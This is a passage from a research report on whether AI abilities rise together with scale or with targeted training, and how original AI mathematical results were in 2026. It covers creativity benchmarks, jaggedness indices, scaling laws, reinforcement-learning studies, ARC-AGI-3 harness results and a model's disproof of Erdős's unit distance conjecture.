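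In the deep world, originality would improve along with everything else, while in the contingent world somebody would have to work on it. Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task they couldn't have been trained for, and seeing whether the scores follow the general dimension. This is difficult because nobody outside the companies knows what the models have been trained for.

### Creativity as part of the general dimension

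Most of these studies leave out creativity. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 models on 67 sets of creative tasks, grouped into six areas, including humour, storytelling and science. One factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance between models. It correlated at 0.62 with a test of general knowledge and at 0.55 with a test of reasoning by analogy, and it barely shrank when the researchers adjusted for scores on the analogy test.

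They also gave five tasks to both people and models, including a short story and a test of scientific creativity. Models' scores were more closely correlated across tasks than people's. This is evidence against the view that AI abilities are fragmented while human abilities are unified, and it is the best support in these studies for the idea that originality improves along with other abilities.

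This evidence supports only a modest kind of originality, however. Beaty and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't easily capture creativity that changes how people think about a subject, rather than recombining existing ideas. That leaves out level 4 and probably much of level 3. The two sets of tasks also rank some models very differently. Among the 80 models that took both, Gemini 2.5 Flash came 14th on the large set and last on the five tasks, while Ministral 8B, a small model, came 69th on the large set and 3rd on the five tasks. Software scored the five tasks for novelty and diversity, so a high score may partly reflect how unusual an answer is rather than how good it is.

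### Rising together and standing level

Even a perfect general factor does not show how high the scores are, because it is calculated from the correlations between them. Adding 30 points to everybody's mark on one test would leave every correlation the same.

Much of the dispute comes from mixing up two meanings of "general" intelligence. Ilić and Gignac note that in psychology the term refers to the correlation between abilities, which exists at every level of ability, whereas people in AI often use it to mean human-level ability. Researchers have found a general factor in dogs, orangutans and deer, but this doesn't imply that these animals are approaching human intelligence.

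In a made-up example, an AI model is scored on two abilities, answering exam questions and choosing research questions, and a typical expert scores 100 on each. Both of the model's scores rise 10 points whenever computation grows tenfold, but its score for choosing research questions starts 30 points lower.

| Computation, compared with the first model | Answering exam questions | Choosing research questions |
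| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70 | 40 |
| 10 | 80 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 70 |
| 1,000,000 | 130 | 100 |

The correlation between the columns is 1, so a single factor explains all the variation in the scores. Yet when the model reaches the expert level in exams, it is still 30 points short of that level in choosing research questions, and closing the gap would take a thousand times more computation. If developers quadrupled their computation every year, that would take about five years.

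The correlation doesn't show how fast each ability improves either. If the second ability gained only 5 points for each tenfold increase in computation, the correlation would still be perfect. But the model that had just matched experts in exams would score 55 in choosing research questions, and would need a billion times more computation to reach 100.

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) gives a reason for caution about examples like this. A small step in test score can be a large step in ability, or the reverse, so "30 points lower" has no exact meaning outside the example. The thousandfold delay doesn't have this problem because it is an amount of computation, and stretching or squeezing either scale wouldn't change it. But we can't assume that real abilities will keep improving at a steady rate.

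The Epoch index can accommodate such delays. It estimates how hard each test is for models, following the method in Ho, Denain and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It could therefore rate a puzzle that any child can solve as much harder than a medical exam and still work just as well.

Proponents of scaling can conclude from the general factor that the next model will probably be better at nearly everything people test, including ordinary creative tasks, and that a language model is not just a collection of unrelated skills. Sceptics can still argue that a model can match experts in every exam and lag far behind them in research. Neither side can use the general factor to draw conclusions about an ability that isn't in the table.

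### Measuring the shape directly

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose ways to measure the part that factor analysis ignores. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, begin with the choice of what to compare, and offer three frameworks:

- Cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning. There are only ten to twenty broad ones, so a profile is easy to read, but it may miss skills that people don't have, and nobody has established that good scores lead to good work in practice.
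- Practical skills, such as writing, coding and creativity. Many existing tests already measure these. However, the list can become very long, and one European catalogue has about 14,000 skills.
- Deployed impacts, meaning the tasks for which people actually use models. This is useful for policymakers but changes with the economy, and it can only describe what has already happened.

For each task i, they then express the model's score in human terms:

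zᵢ = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

They cut off any value above 3 or below −3, so that one extreme result doesn't outweigh the others. The set of values is the jaggedness profile, and the jaggedness index, J, is their standard deviation. A model that is equally far above or below people at everything has a J of 0, however good or bad it is. Leaving aside the cut-off, J would stay the same at every level of computation in the invented example with exams and research questions, because the gap never closes.

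Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on a mathematics competition and −1.02 on visual puzzles, which gives a J of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, which lowers J to 0.91. They describe this as Gemini becoming smoother, but they offer the example only to illustrate the method.

It also shows how the method can mislead. The competition has 15 questions, and a perfect score gives a z of about 2.50, compared with about 1.57 for a perfect score on the puzzles. A model with full marks on both would therefore have a J of about 0.47, and any model close to full marks would have a J close to that, however well it could do on harder questions. The two human averages also come from different groups, since people who enter a mathematics competition are much better at mathematics than most adults. If the model were compared with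 ordinary adults on both tests, it would look far more jagged.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a more ambitious profile in *A Definition of AGI*. According to Krakauer, they define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their profile covers ten areas from a standard theory of human mental abilities, and they applied it to GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, reports that the systems they evaluated don't pass, because they must match people in every area and their abilities are jagged. It credits the definition with fixing the ten areas in advance, so that a developer can't pass by selecting only the areas where its system does well.

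The choice of areas also has a drawback, because psychologists based them on which skills go together in people, and skills may group differently in models. Ilić and Gignac looked for four such groups in their 591 models and found that specialised knowledge and skill in reading and writing, which are separate abilities in people, formed a single ability in the models. An area that makes sense for people could also combine a model's great strength and great weakness into one average score that shows neither.

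### Counting scientific ideas

Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, come closest to the question of new scientific ideas. Their test, SciAidanBench, has 155 open-ended questions from researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory, such as how one might detect a new fundamental force. They gave it to 19 base models, or 30 counting different settings. The procedure is simple:

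1. The model proposes an idea.
2. A program compares the idea with the model's earlier ones, and a second language model judges how similar it is to them and how coherent it is.
3. If the idea is different enough and coherent enough, the model sees its list so far and has to add another.
4. When an idea fails, the round ends, and the score is the number of ideas that passed.

Mathur and colleagues compared the results with those of an older test that does the same with general questions. They emphasise that the two rankings differ and that gains in general creativity did not carry over evenly to science. OpenAI's models, for example, improved much on the general questions but seemed to level off on the scientific ones, while Anthropic's did better in science than expected from their general scores.

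But the correlation between the tests of general and scientific creativity was 0.76, about the same as Epoch AI's median for pairs of ordinary tests. This result fits a general factor at least as well as it fits fragmentation.

They also found that stronger models were more erratic, producing dozens of ideas on some questions and very few on others. The stopping rule would produce much of this by itself. If every question were equally hard, so that each of a model's new ideas had the same chance of failing, a model that averaged 4 ideas per question would have a standard deviation of about 4.5, and one that averaged 35 would have a standard deviation of about 35.

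The larger problem is that a count of ideas is a poor measure of scientific creativity. An idea only has to differ from the model's own earlier answers, so a model could score well by listing textbook ideas. Each idea needs just 15 points out of 100 for coherence, and nobody checks whether it would work. The count also ignores importance, so Kekulé's ring structure for benzene would have counted as one idea. Some of the questions require little creativity, such as one that asks for a cause of peak broadening in X-ray diffraction. Another asks for an experiment to disprove Bell's theorem, a mathematical result about quantum physics. The best answer is that no experiment can disprove a theorem, but a model that repeats this answer gets no credit for a second idea.

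The test measures whether a model can keep producing ideas without repeating itself, an ability that would be useful in a program like Branwen's daydreaming loop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from about 19 ideas per question to between 32 and 36 when it could reason before answering. The base model was the same, so the gain came from thinking time. Scientists would have to judge whether any of the extra ideas were good.

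### Are the profiles becoming smoother?

If scaling evened out models' abilities, the sceptics' objection would matter less with each generation. The evidence so far is thin and mixed. The fall in Gemini's jaggedness index suggests that abilities are evening out, but it rests on two tests with low ceilings. The erratic results on SciAidanBench suggest the opposite, though they partly reflect the stopping rule.

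Krakauer's results don't establish that models are becoming more uneven. On four tests, the general dimension accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the following months, and 64% among the first models trained to reason at length. The last figure comes from just four models. Models released close together also differ less in overall ability, and this alone lowers the correlations, just as running speed and spelling are less correlated within a single school year than across a whole school. Even a real fall in the general dimension's share would mean that models had become less like each other, with different companies specialising in different things. It wouldn't show whether any of them had moved closer to the human profile or further from it.

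Morris and colleagues expect models to stay jagged, though they accept that the unevenness could be a stage on the way to more general systems. They leave measuring real models to future research. That research would need scores from several generations of models on many tests, with comparable groups of people for each test and enough difficult questions to keep the best models from reaching the maximum score.

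## Whether abilities arrive with scale or with training aimed at them

Models have improved at almost everything at the same time. This may be because abilities appear on their own as models grow, or because developers supplied suitable data and rewards for each one. Experiments on training can help distinguish between these explanations.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, from the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best-known one, which they published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

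loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The second term is the error that comes from the model's limited size, and the third is the error that comes from the limited amount of text. Both get smaller as N and D grow. The 1.69 stays, because nobody can predict perfectly what a writer will say next. (Researchers at Epoch AI later disputed the exact numbers, but not the form of the law.)

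Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.94. Increasing both the parameters and the tokens tenfold would take about a hundred times the computation and lower the loss to about 1.81. This means the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token would rise from about 14% to about 16%.

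That small improvement could hide a large change in what the model can do, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in a million is the decisive step in a difficult proof, and a larger model raises the probability it gives those tokens from 1/100 to 1/2. It would be far better at proofs, but its loss would fall by only about 0.000004. Predicting football reports slightly better could lower the loss by just as much. Developers can therefore use the formula to predict how much a larger model's loss will fall, but not which tasks it will master.

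### Sudden jumps and how researchers score them

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected many examples of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score jumped. Perhaps originality could also appear suddenly in larger models.

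Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that some of the jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and one mistake spoils the answer. If a model gets each step right independently with probability p, it solves the problem with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of solving the whole problem |
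| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

If a model's chance of getting each step of a ten-step problem right rises steadily from 80% to 95%, its chance of getting the final answer right rises from 11% to 60%, so marking only the final answer shows a much larger jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, the sudden jump in its scores became a smooth rise. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for nearly correct answers.

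Later work didn't fully support either side. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) found that models did no better than chance on some tasks until their loss fell below a certain level, even with metrics that gave partial credit, so some of the jumps are real. But a small model trained on more text did about as well as a larger one with the same loss, so size wasn't essential. Predicting the jumps is still hard. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Nicholas Lourie and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed published results and found that performance improved predictably with scale in only 39% of cases.

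In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues trained models of different sizes on examples of a task. They found that performance on the task jumped at a smaller model size than it did without this training, and the more examples they used, the smaller that size was. Size and targeted training can therefore partly replace each other, at least for tasks that have examples to train on.

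The all-or-nothing metric is often the right one for science, since one false step invalidates a proof. Discoveries could therefore arrive suddenly even if the abilities behind them improve smoothly. But the calculation assumes that the model has some chance of success at each step. If one of the ten steps needs an idea that the model never produces, its overall success rate stays at zero however good it gets at the other nine.

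### Chess in GPT-4

In a 2026 talk, transcribed as *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), Karpathy said GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5 because someone at OpenAI had decided to add a huge amount of chess data to the pre-training set. He recalled that many people instead saw the gain as a normal result of models getting more capable. His only source for his own explanation was that he "saw it on the internet".

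The story probably comes from an appendix to OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). It confirms that GPT-4's pre-training data included chess games, as lists of moves, and that OpenAI used only games by players rated 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player. But the appendix doesn't give the number of games or attribute the improvement to them. Karpathy's written summary, published after the talk and reposted by MarketNews, is also more careful, saying only that extra chess data may have been a reason.

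In 2024, Willison used the same appendix to explain why no other company's models had shown any talent for chess. That supports Karpathy, since other companies had large models too. But in the experiments Willison was writing about, by the blogger Dynomight, the newer GPT-4o played worse than an old model from the GPT-3.5 series. It came close to the old model only after Dynomight showed it three examples and had it repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next one. Chess ability evidently didn't rise steadily from one generation to the next, and it depended partly on the prompt.

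To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to train two models of the same size, one with the chess games and one without. Until someone publishes such a comparison, Karpathy's explanation is plausible but unproven.

He draws a general rule from the example, which is that models excel where results are easy to verify and the companies care about the task. His summary turns this into a rough formula:

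capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

The formula is best read loosely, with "data coverage" meaning coverage of the field. If the term meant examples of the result itself, it would be zero for every discovery that nobody has made yet, and the multiplication would rule out discoveries that models have already made. With the broader meaning, the formula predicts that models will make discoveries mainly in well-documented fields that companies have chosen to work on.

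In *More open questions*, Patel asks whether the same is true of recent progress as a whole. He thinks better data is arguably the main reason models have improved over the last few years, but he doesn't know whether newer models also learn more from each example. He is also unsure whether agents that can program for long periods needed a real breakthrough or just more practice environments.

Patel asks because robotics has little data, so progress there depends on learning more from each example. The question also matters for new ideas, since developers can't collect examples of a theory nobody has proposed. Comparing an old and a new kind of model trained on identical data would help answer the question, but the leading companies keep most details of their training data secret.

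### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of training aimed at an ability. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. With k = 1, pass@k measures reliability. With k in the hundreds, it measures how many problems the model can solve at all, even if it rarely does.

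An invented example shows how reinforcement learning can raise a model's average success rate per attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. Before training, the model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. Afterwards, it has a 70% chance of solving each of 60 problems and no chance of solving the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
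| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 42% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 128 | over 99% | 60% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen and Llama models with up to 32 billion parameters, which they tested on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but the models without it overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematical benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its version with reinforcement learning when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the success rate on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

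A base model could get many answers right by luck with enough guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning on the hardest problems. In a set of school mathematics questions, the base model had answered 25 of the hardest ones correctly at least once, and for 24 of them at least one answer had valid reasoning. The trained model did so for 23 out of 25. Luck is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by chance.

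Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models relied on reasoning that the base models could already produce. By contrast, they found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked answers, helped a model solve problems that its base model couldn't. But the stronger model must already be able to solve those problems, so distillation can't explain where an idea that is new to everyone comes from.

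These models were small, and their developers had mostly used narrow sets of problems for the reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could enable a model to solve problems its base model could not. A few weeks later, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia tested this in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for longer than usual, on about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. It learned to do some tasks that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong, the training did not widen the range of problems the model could solve, or even narrowed it, as Yue and colleagues had found.

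Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue then built artificial problems so that they knew exactly what a model's pre-training data contained. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), they report that reinforcement learning did extend a model's abilities, but only when pre-training had left room for improvement and the problems were just beyond what the model could already do reliably.

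Difficulty matters so much because a model in reinforcement learning learns from its successes, and it learns nothing from a problem it never solves. In their training runs, Yue and colleagues gave the model eight attempts at a problem in each round. If the chance of success is 1 in 10,000, about one round in 1,250 contains a success. If the model practices on easier problems first and its chance rises to 1 in 10, more than half of the rounds do. A planned sequence from easier to harder problems is called a curriculum. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues against Yue and colleagues' view, so the dispute was still going on in June 2026.

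The evidence so far suggests that short reinforcement learning on familiar kinds of problems mostly makes a model more reliable, while longer training on suitable problems can extend what it is able to do. Testing this requires comparing the base model with the trained one, and nobody outside the companies that build the largest models has access to both versions of them.

On long tasks, a model that becomes more reliable can in effect gain a new ability. A model that gets each step of a 100-step proof right 80% of the time would complete the proof about once in five billion attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete it about once in 170. Both could write the proof in principle, but only the second is likely to in practice. Reinforcement learning could therefore lead to discoveries even if it only made models more reliable at steps they can already produce.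 A model trained this way would still fail on a proof with a step that it can't produce at all.

### ARC-AGI-3, before and after GPT-6 Astra

To test whether a model's abilities extend beyond its training, researchers need tasks that its developers couldn't easily have prepared for. Chollet released ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, in March 2026 to try to provide such tasks. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game takes place on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The games contain no words or numbers, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. The official scores come from private games, which the designers made different from the public ones.

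The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% on a level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Systems that need fewer actions than people can earn slightly more than 100%, up to a cap. Later levels count for more, so a system that completed only the first of five levels in every game, as efficiently as people, would score about 6.7% overall. The best score at the release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

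The foundation argued at the time that language models were still bound to "task-specific training". It had reason to doubt high scores on its earlier tests. Gemini 3, for example, had used the tests' colour code correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The foundation suspected that the leading models had seen many similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and learn from the successes, millions of times.

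Six months later, the results were very different. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

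In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model writes notes that it can carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so they still fit. OpenAI designed these features for its own models.

The model was the same, so size and training can't explain the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%. Memory is the most likely explanation. Patel gives figures for Llama 3 70B, one of Meta's models, that suggest how much a model can lose when a harness discards its intermediate work. The model's working memory takes up 320 kilobytes for each token it is currently reading, but its parameters have room for only 0.075 bits for each token of its training text, a 35-million-fold difference. Even with good notes, a model whose intermediate work has been discarded still has to reconstruct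 much of it.

Reasoning effort mattered far less once the harness kept the model's reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

A harness can also raise a score in a way that is weaker evidence of the model's ability. In the March tests, a harness that researchers had built around three of the public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of another game. On yet another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that people had supplied a strategy that happened to suit some of the games. The Provider Adapter harness instead supplies general memory, which is easier to count as part of the AI system, and it worked on nearly all the games.

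But the harness doesn't explain all of the progress since March. According to TNW, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness. Astra's 62.7% with the same harness is about eight times as high. Many reports, including one of TNW's own, unfairly compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%.

We can't tell how much of that rise came from size, because we don't know what Astra practised on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. If OpenAI also trained Astra on thousands of similar games, that training could explain the rise, as in the chess case. Memorising those games wouldn't help with the private ones, but practice at exploring unfamiliar games still would.

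The result does count against the claim that models can't cope with unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems, even after the systems could solve the games. But with the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It also invented a compact notation for the objects, the rules and its plans. Scientists do something similar when they try an intervention, record the result and form a theory about it.

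The games are much tidier than science, though, with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize acknowledges that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. A player who works out the rules has also found something the game's designer already knew.

### Sutskever's two students

Sutskever's view that models generalise much worse than people is a claim about how they learn. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he explained it to Patel by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every problem he can find and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career.

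Sutskever said that models are like the first student, but more extreme. Developers collect every competition problem ever set, create variations to get even more, and train the model on all of them. He also suspected that researchers choose what to train models on with an eye to the tests they want to do well in at release. This would explain how a model can excel at hard tests and still make absurd mistakes in practical work. In his example, a model fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

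People also need much less practice. Sutskever mentioned that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, according to Transformer. Evolution may have given people a head start in driving, because their ancestors needed to see and move well, but it can hardly have prepared them for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. Sutskever concluded that people have a better way of learning. He thought scaling models up a hundredfold would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything, and that the field needed new research ideas.

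The obvious reply is that general-purpose training has since carried over to research. A general-purpose model refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture, Astra has solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, and OpenAI says Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Open problems have no known solutions to practise on, so what a model learned from solved problems must have helped it with an unsolved one. Sutskever's description of his first student suggested that such a student would be unlikely to solve open problems.

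This is a good answer to the claim that models only repeat what they have practised, but a weaker answer to Sutskever, who doubted that the skill would carry over to other kinds of work. Mathematics is one of the subjects models have practised most, and even his first student might do well on an unfamiliar programming problem. To test whether mathematical skill carries over, we would need to take a model trained heavily in mathematics and very little in, say, experimental biology, and see whether it could choose good experiments.

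The successes in mathematics also don't show how much practice the models needed. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring that, but it counts only the actions a player takes during the test, not earlier practice. A person who had already played 10,000 puzzle games would probably need few actions too.

A model that learns inefficiently may still have new ideas in mathematics, where a computer can check millions of attempts. Inefficient learning is a much bigger obstacle in fields where each attempt takes a three-month experiment.

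## What was new in the mathematical results of 2026

General-purpose models have solved open mathematical problems, but a correct solution can be very original or hardly original at all. To judge how original a proof is, mathematicians have to trace each part of it to its origin. They have done this thoroughly for the unit distance problem but have barely started on the most famous result of the year, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November.

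### The unit distance problem

How many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart among n points on a flat surface? A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, since each point inside the grid has four nearest neighbours and each pair contains two points.

In 1946 Erdős found a better way to use the grid. In a large grid with a spacing of 1, a point far from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If we shrink the grid until √65 becomes 1, it has about 8n pairs at the right distance. The number 1105 is a sum of two squares in four ways, which gives about 16n. But these numbers grow quickly, and the grid has to be big enough to hold the distances. The number of pairs therefore grows only a little faster than n, at a rate of

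n^(1 + c/log log n)

where c is a constant. As n grows, log log n grows too, extremely slowly, and the exponent sinks back towards 1.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that the exponent always approaches 1 as n grows. He could prove only that the number of pairs is at most of order n^(3/2). In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered this to n^(4/3), and nobody has lowered the exponent since. The proof that OpenAI (2026) announced in May disproves the conjecture by showing that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

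### From the grid to number fields

*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a shorter version of the model's proof, followed by a personal comment from each of the nine mathematicians. The proof starts from Erdős's grid, whose points can be written as a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some primes can be factored in this arithmetic, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Both factors are the same distance from zero, so dividing one by the other gives a number exactly 1 from zero, (3 + 4i)/5. The prime 13 likewise gives (5 + 12i)/13. Adding one of these numbers to any point moves it a distance of exactly 1, so a construction with many such numbers has many unit distances.

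The model replaced a + bi with richer systems called number fields, which contain further roots. Take numbers of the form a + b√2. The rules of arithmetic don't distinguish √2 from −√2, so 1 + √2 can be read as about 2.41 or as about −0.41. The degree of a field is the number of such readings. If we use all the readings of a number as its coordinates, the whole numbers of the field form a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions. The construction then goes like this:

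1. Choose a field whose numbers have f different readings as points in a plane (with their mirror images, the degree is 2f), and a fixed denominator for the fractions.
2. Find many numbers in the resulting lattice that are exactly 1 from zero in every reading.
3. Keep the lattice points that lie within a fixed distance R of zero in every reading.
4. Move these points by the numbers from step 2. In every reading, each point ends up exactly 1 from where it started, and points that were not too near the boundary stay inside it.
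5. Keep one reading of each point and throw the others away. This projects the lattice onto the plane, where no two points coincide and the pairs are still 1 apart.

The number of points is at most A^f and the number of pairs is at least B^f, up to a factor of two, where A and B do not depend on f. If A were 100 and B were 110, the exponent would stay above log 110 ÷ log 100, or about 1.02, however large f became. So the proof needs fields of ever higher degree in which B stays larger than A.

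In most sequences of fields, the lattice thins out too fast as the degree grows. But in the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed that there are infinite towers of fields, each inside the next, in which the thinning stays limited. In some of these towers, a single prime, such as 101, also splits into as many factors as the degree allows. The number of ways to combine those factors then grows exponentially with f. Some combinations don't correspond to a number in the field, so the proof sorts the combinations into classes and compares members of the largest class, which always gives numbers in the field of the required kind.

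The gain is tiny, but any fixed gain refutes the conjecture. In the simplified proof, the exponent is about 1 + 6.24 × 10^−38, so the extra factor would not double the number of pairs until n had about 5 × 10^36 digits. The number theorist Will Sawin, one of the nine, then raised the exponent to 1.014, which doubles the number of pairs at around 3 × 10^21 points.

### Where the ingredients came from

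Alon and colleagues traced nearly every part of the proof to earlier work. The last column gives this report's own levels.

| Ingredient | Earlier work | Level of the model's contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lattice with many equal distances | Erdős, 1946 | 1 |
| Towers of fields with controlled thinning | Golod and Shafarevich, 1964 | 1 |
| Towers in which chosen primes split | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, 2021, in a stronger form than the model used | 1 |
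| Sorting combinations of prime factors into classes | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, 2007, who needed one number where the model needed many | 2 |
| Lattices from such towers | Lenstra, 1986, for codes, and Litsyn and Tsfasman, 1987, for packing spheres | 2 |
| Keeping R fixed, letting the degree grow and projecting onto the plane | None for this problem | 2, perhaps 3 |

Sébastien Bubeck, who works on mathematics at OpenAI, has said that nothing fundamentally new was invented. In Alon and colleagues, the number theorist Arul Shankar calls the argument a "very 'human' proof" but an extremely ingenious one, and concludes that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". These views don't really contradict each other, because Bubeck was talking about the parts of the argument, and the "idea" Shankar praises is the decision to combine known parts in an unusual way.

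Whether the result reaches level 3 depends on the last row, and for now level 2 is the safer rating. A new method should work on more than the problem it was made for, as Mullis's did. Sawin tried to extend the construction to two neighbouring problems, the smallest possible number of different distances among n points and the number of unit distances in three-dimensional space, and found serious obstacles in both. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, expects number theorists to try it on other problems.

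Bloom asked whether the proof had taught people anything about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes". The proof shows that deep number theory has more bearing on geometry than anyone suspected. But it introduces no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof that Erdős was right would probably have needed.

### Why people had missed it

Noga Alon thinks every mathematician in the area had worked on the problem at some point. Bloom thinks they failed because it was unlikely that any one person would spend serious time on the problem, try to refute a conjecture that Erdős kept saying was true, believe that generalising his grid to other number fields could work, and know enough about towers of fields to finish the proof.

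The third condition was harder to meet than it sounds. The natural way to generalise the grid is to choose one richer field and take more and more of its points. Sawin shows that this gives exactly Erdős's old rate for every field, so a mathematician who tried it would conclude that the choice of field makes no difference. Jacob Tsimerman looked for a counterexample using families of fields of bounded degree. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails.

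The model did spend that time. Shankar read an abridged version of its working and saw that most of the effort went into looking for a counterexample. The model went through many ideas quickly until one looked promising, then followed that one methodically. At one point it wrote that number fields "deserve a closer look". Tsimerman suggests that AI can work in difficult areas for longer than people without feeling overwhelmed, though he adds that this isn't yet reliably true.

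Patience and breadth may not be the whole explanation, because human experts have plenty of both when they work together. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same nine specialists would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one, and they had spent as long on it as they later spent on the model's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble them. If she is right, the model's main contribution was to work on an answer that few people took seriously. Daniel Litt concludes that his own profession may have missed some good results because it gives mathematicians incentives to specialise.

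Timothy Gowers proposes measuring difficulty by the hints an expert would need. If the shortest useful hint is k bits long and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

since without the hint the expert could try all 2^k possibilities. For this proof the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to let the degree grow while using only small primes. The first is a single bit, although a surprising one, which had never occurred to Gowers when he thought about the problem. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated human proof about different distances would need a much longer list.

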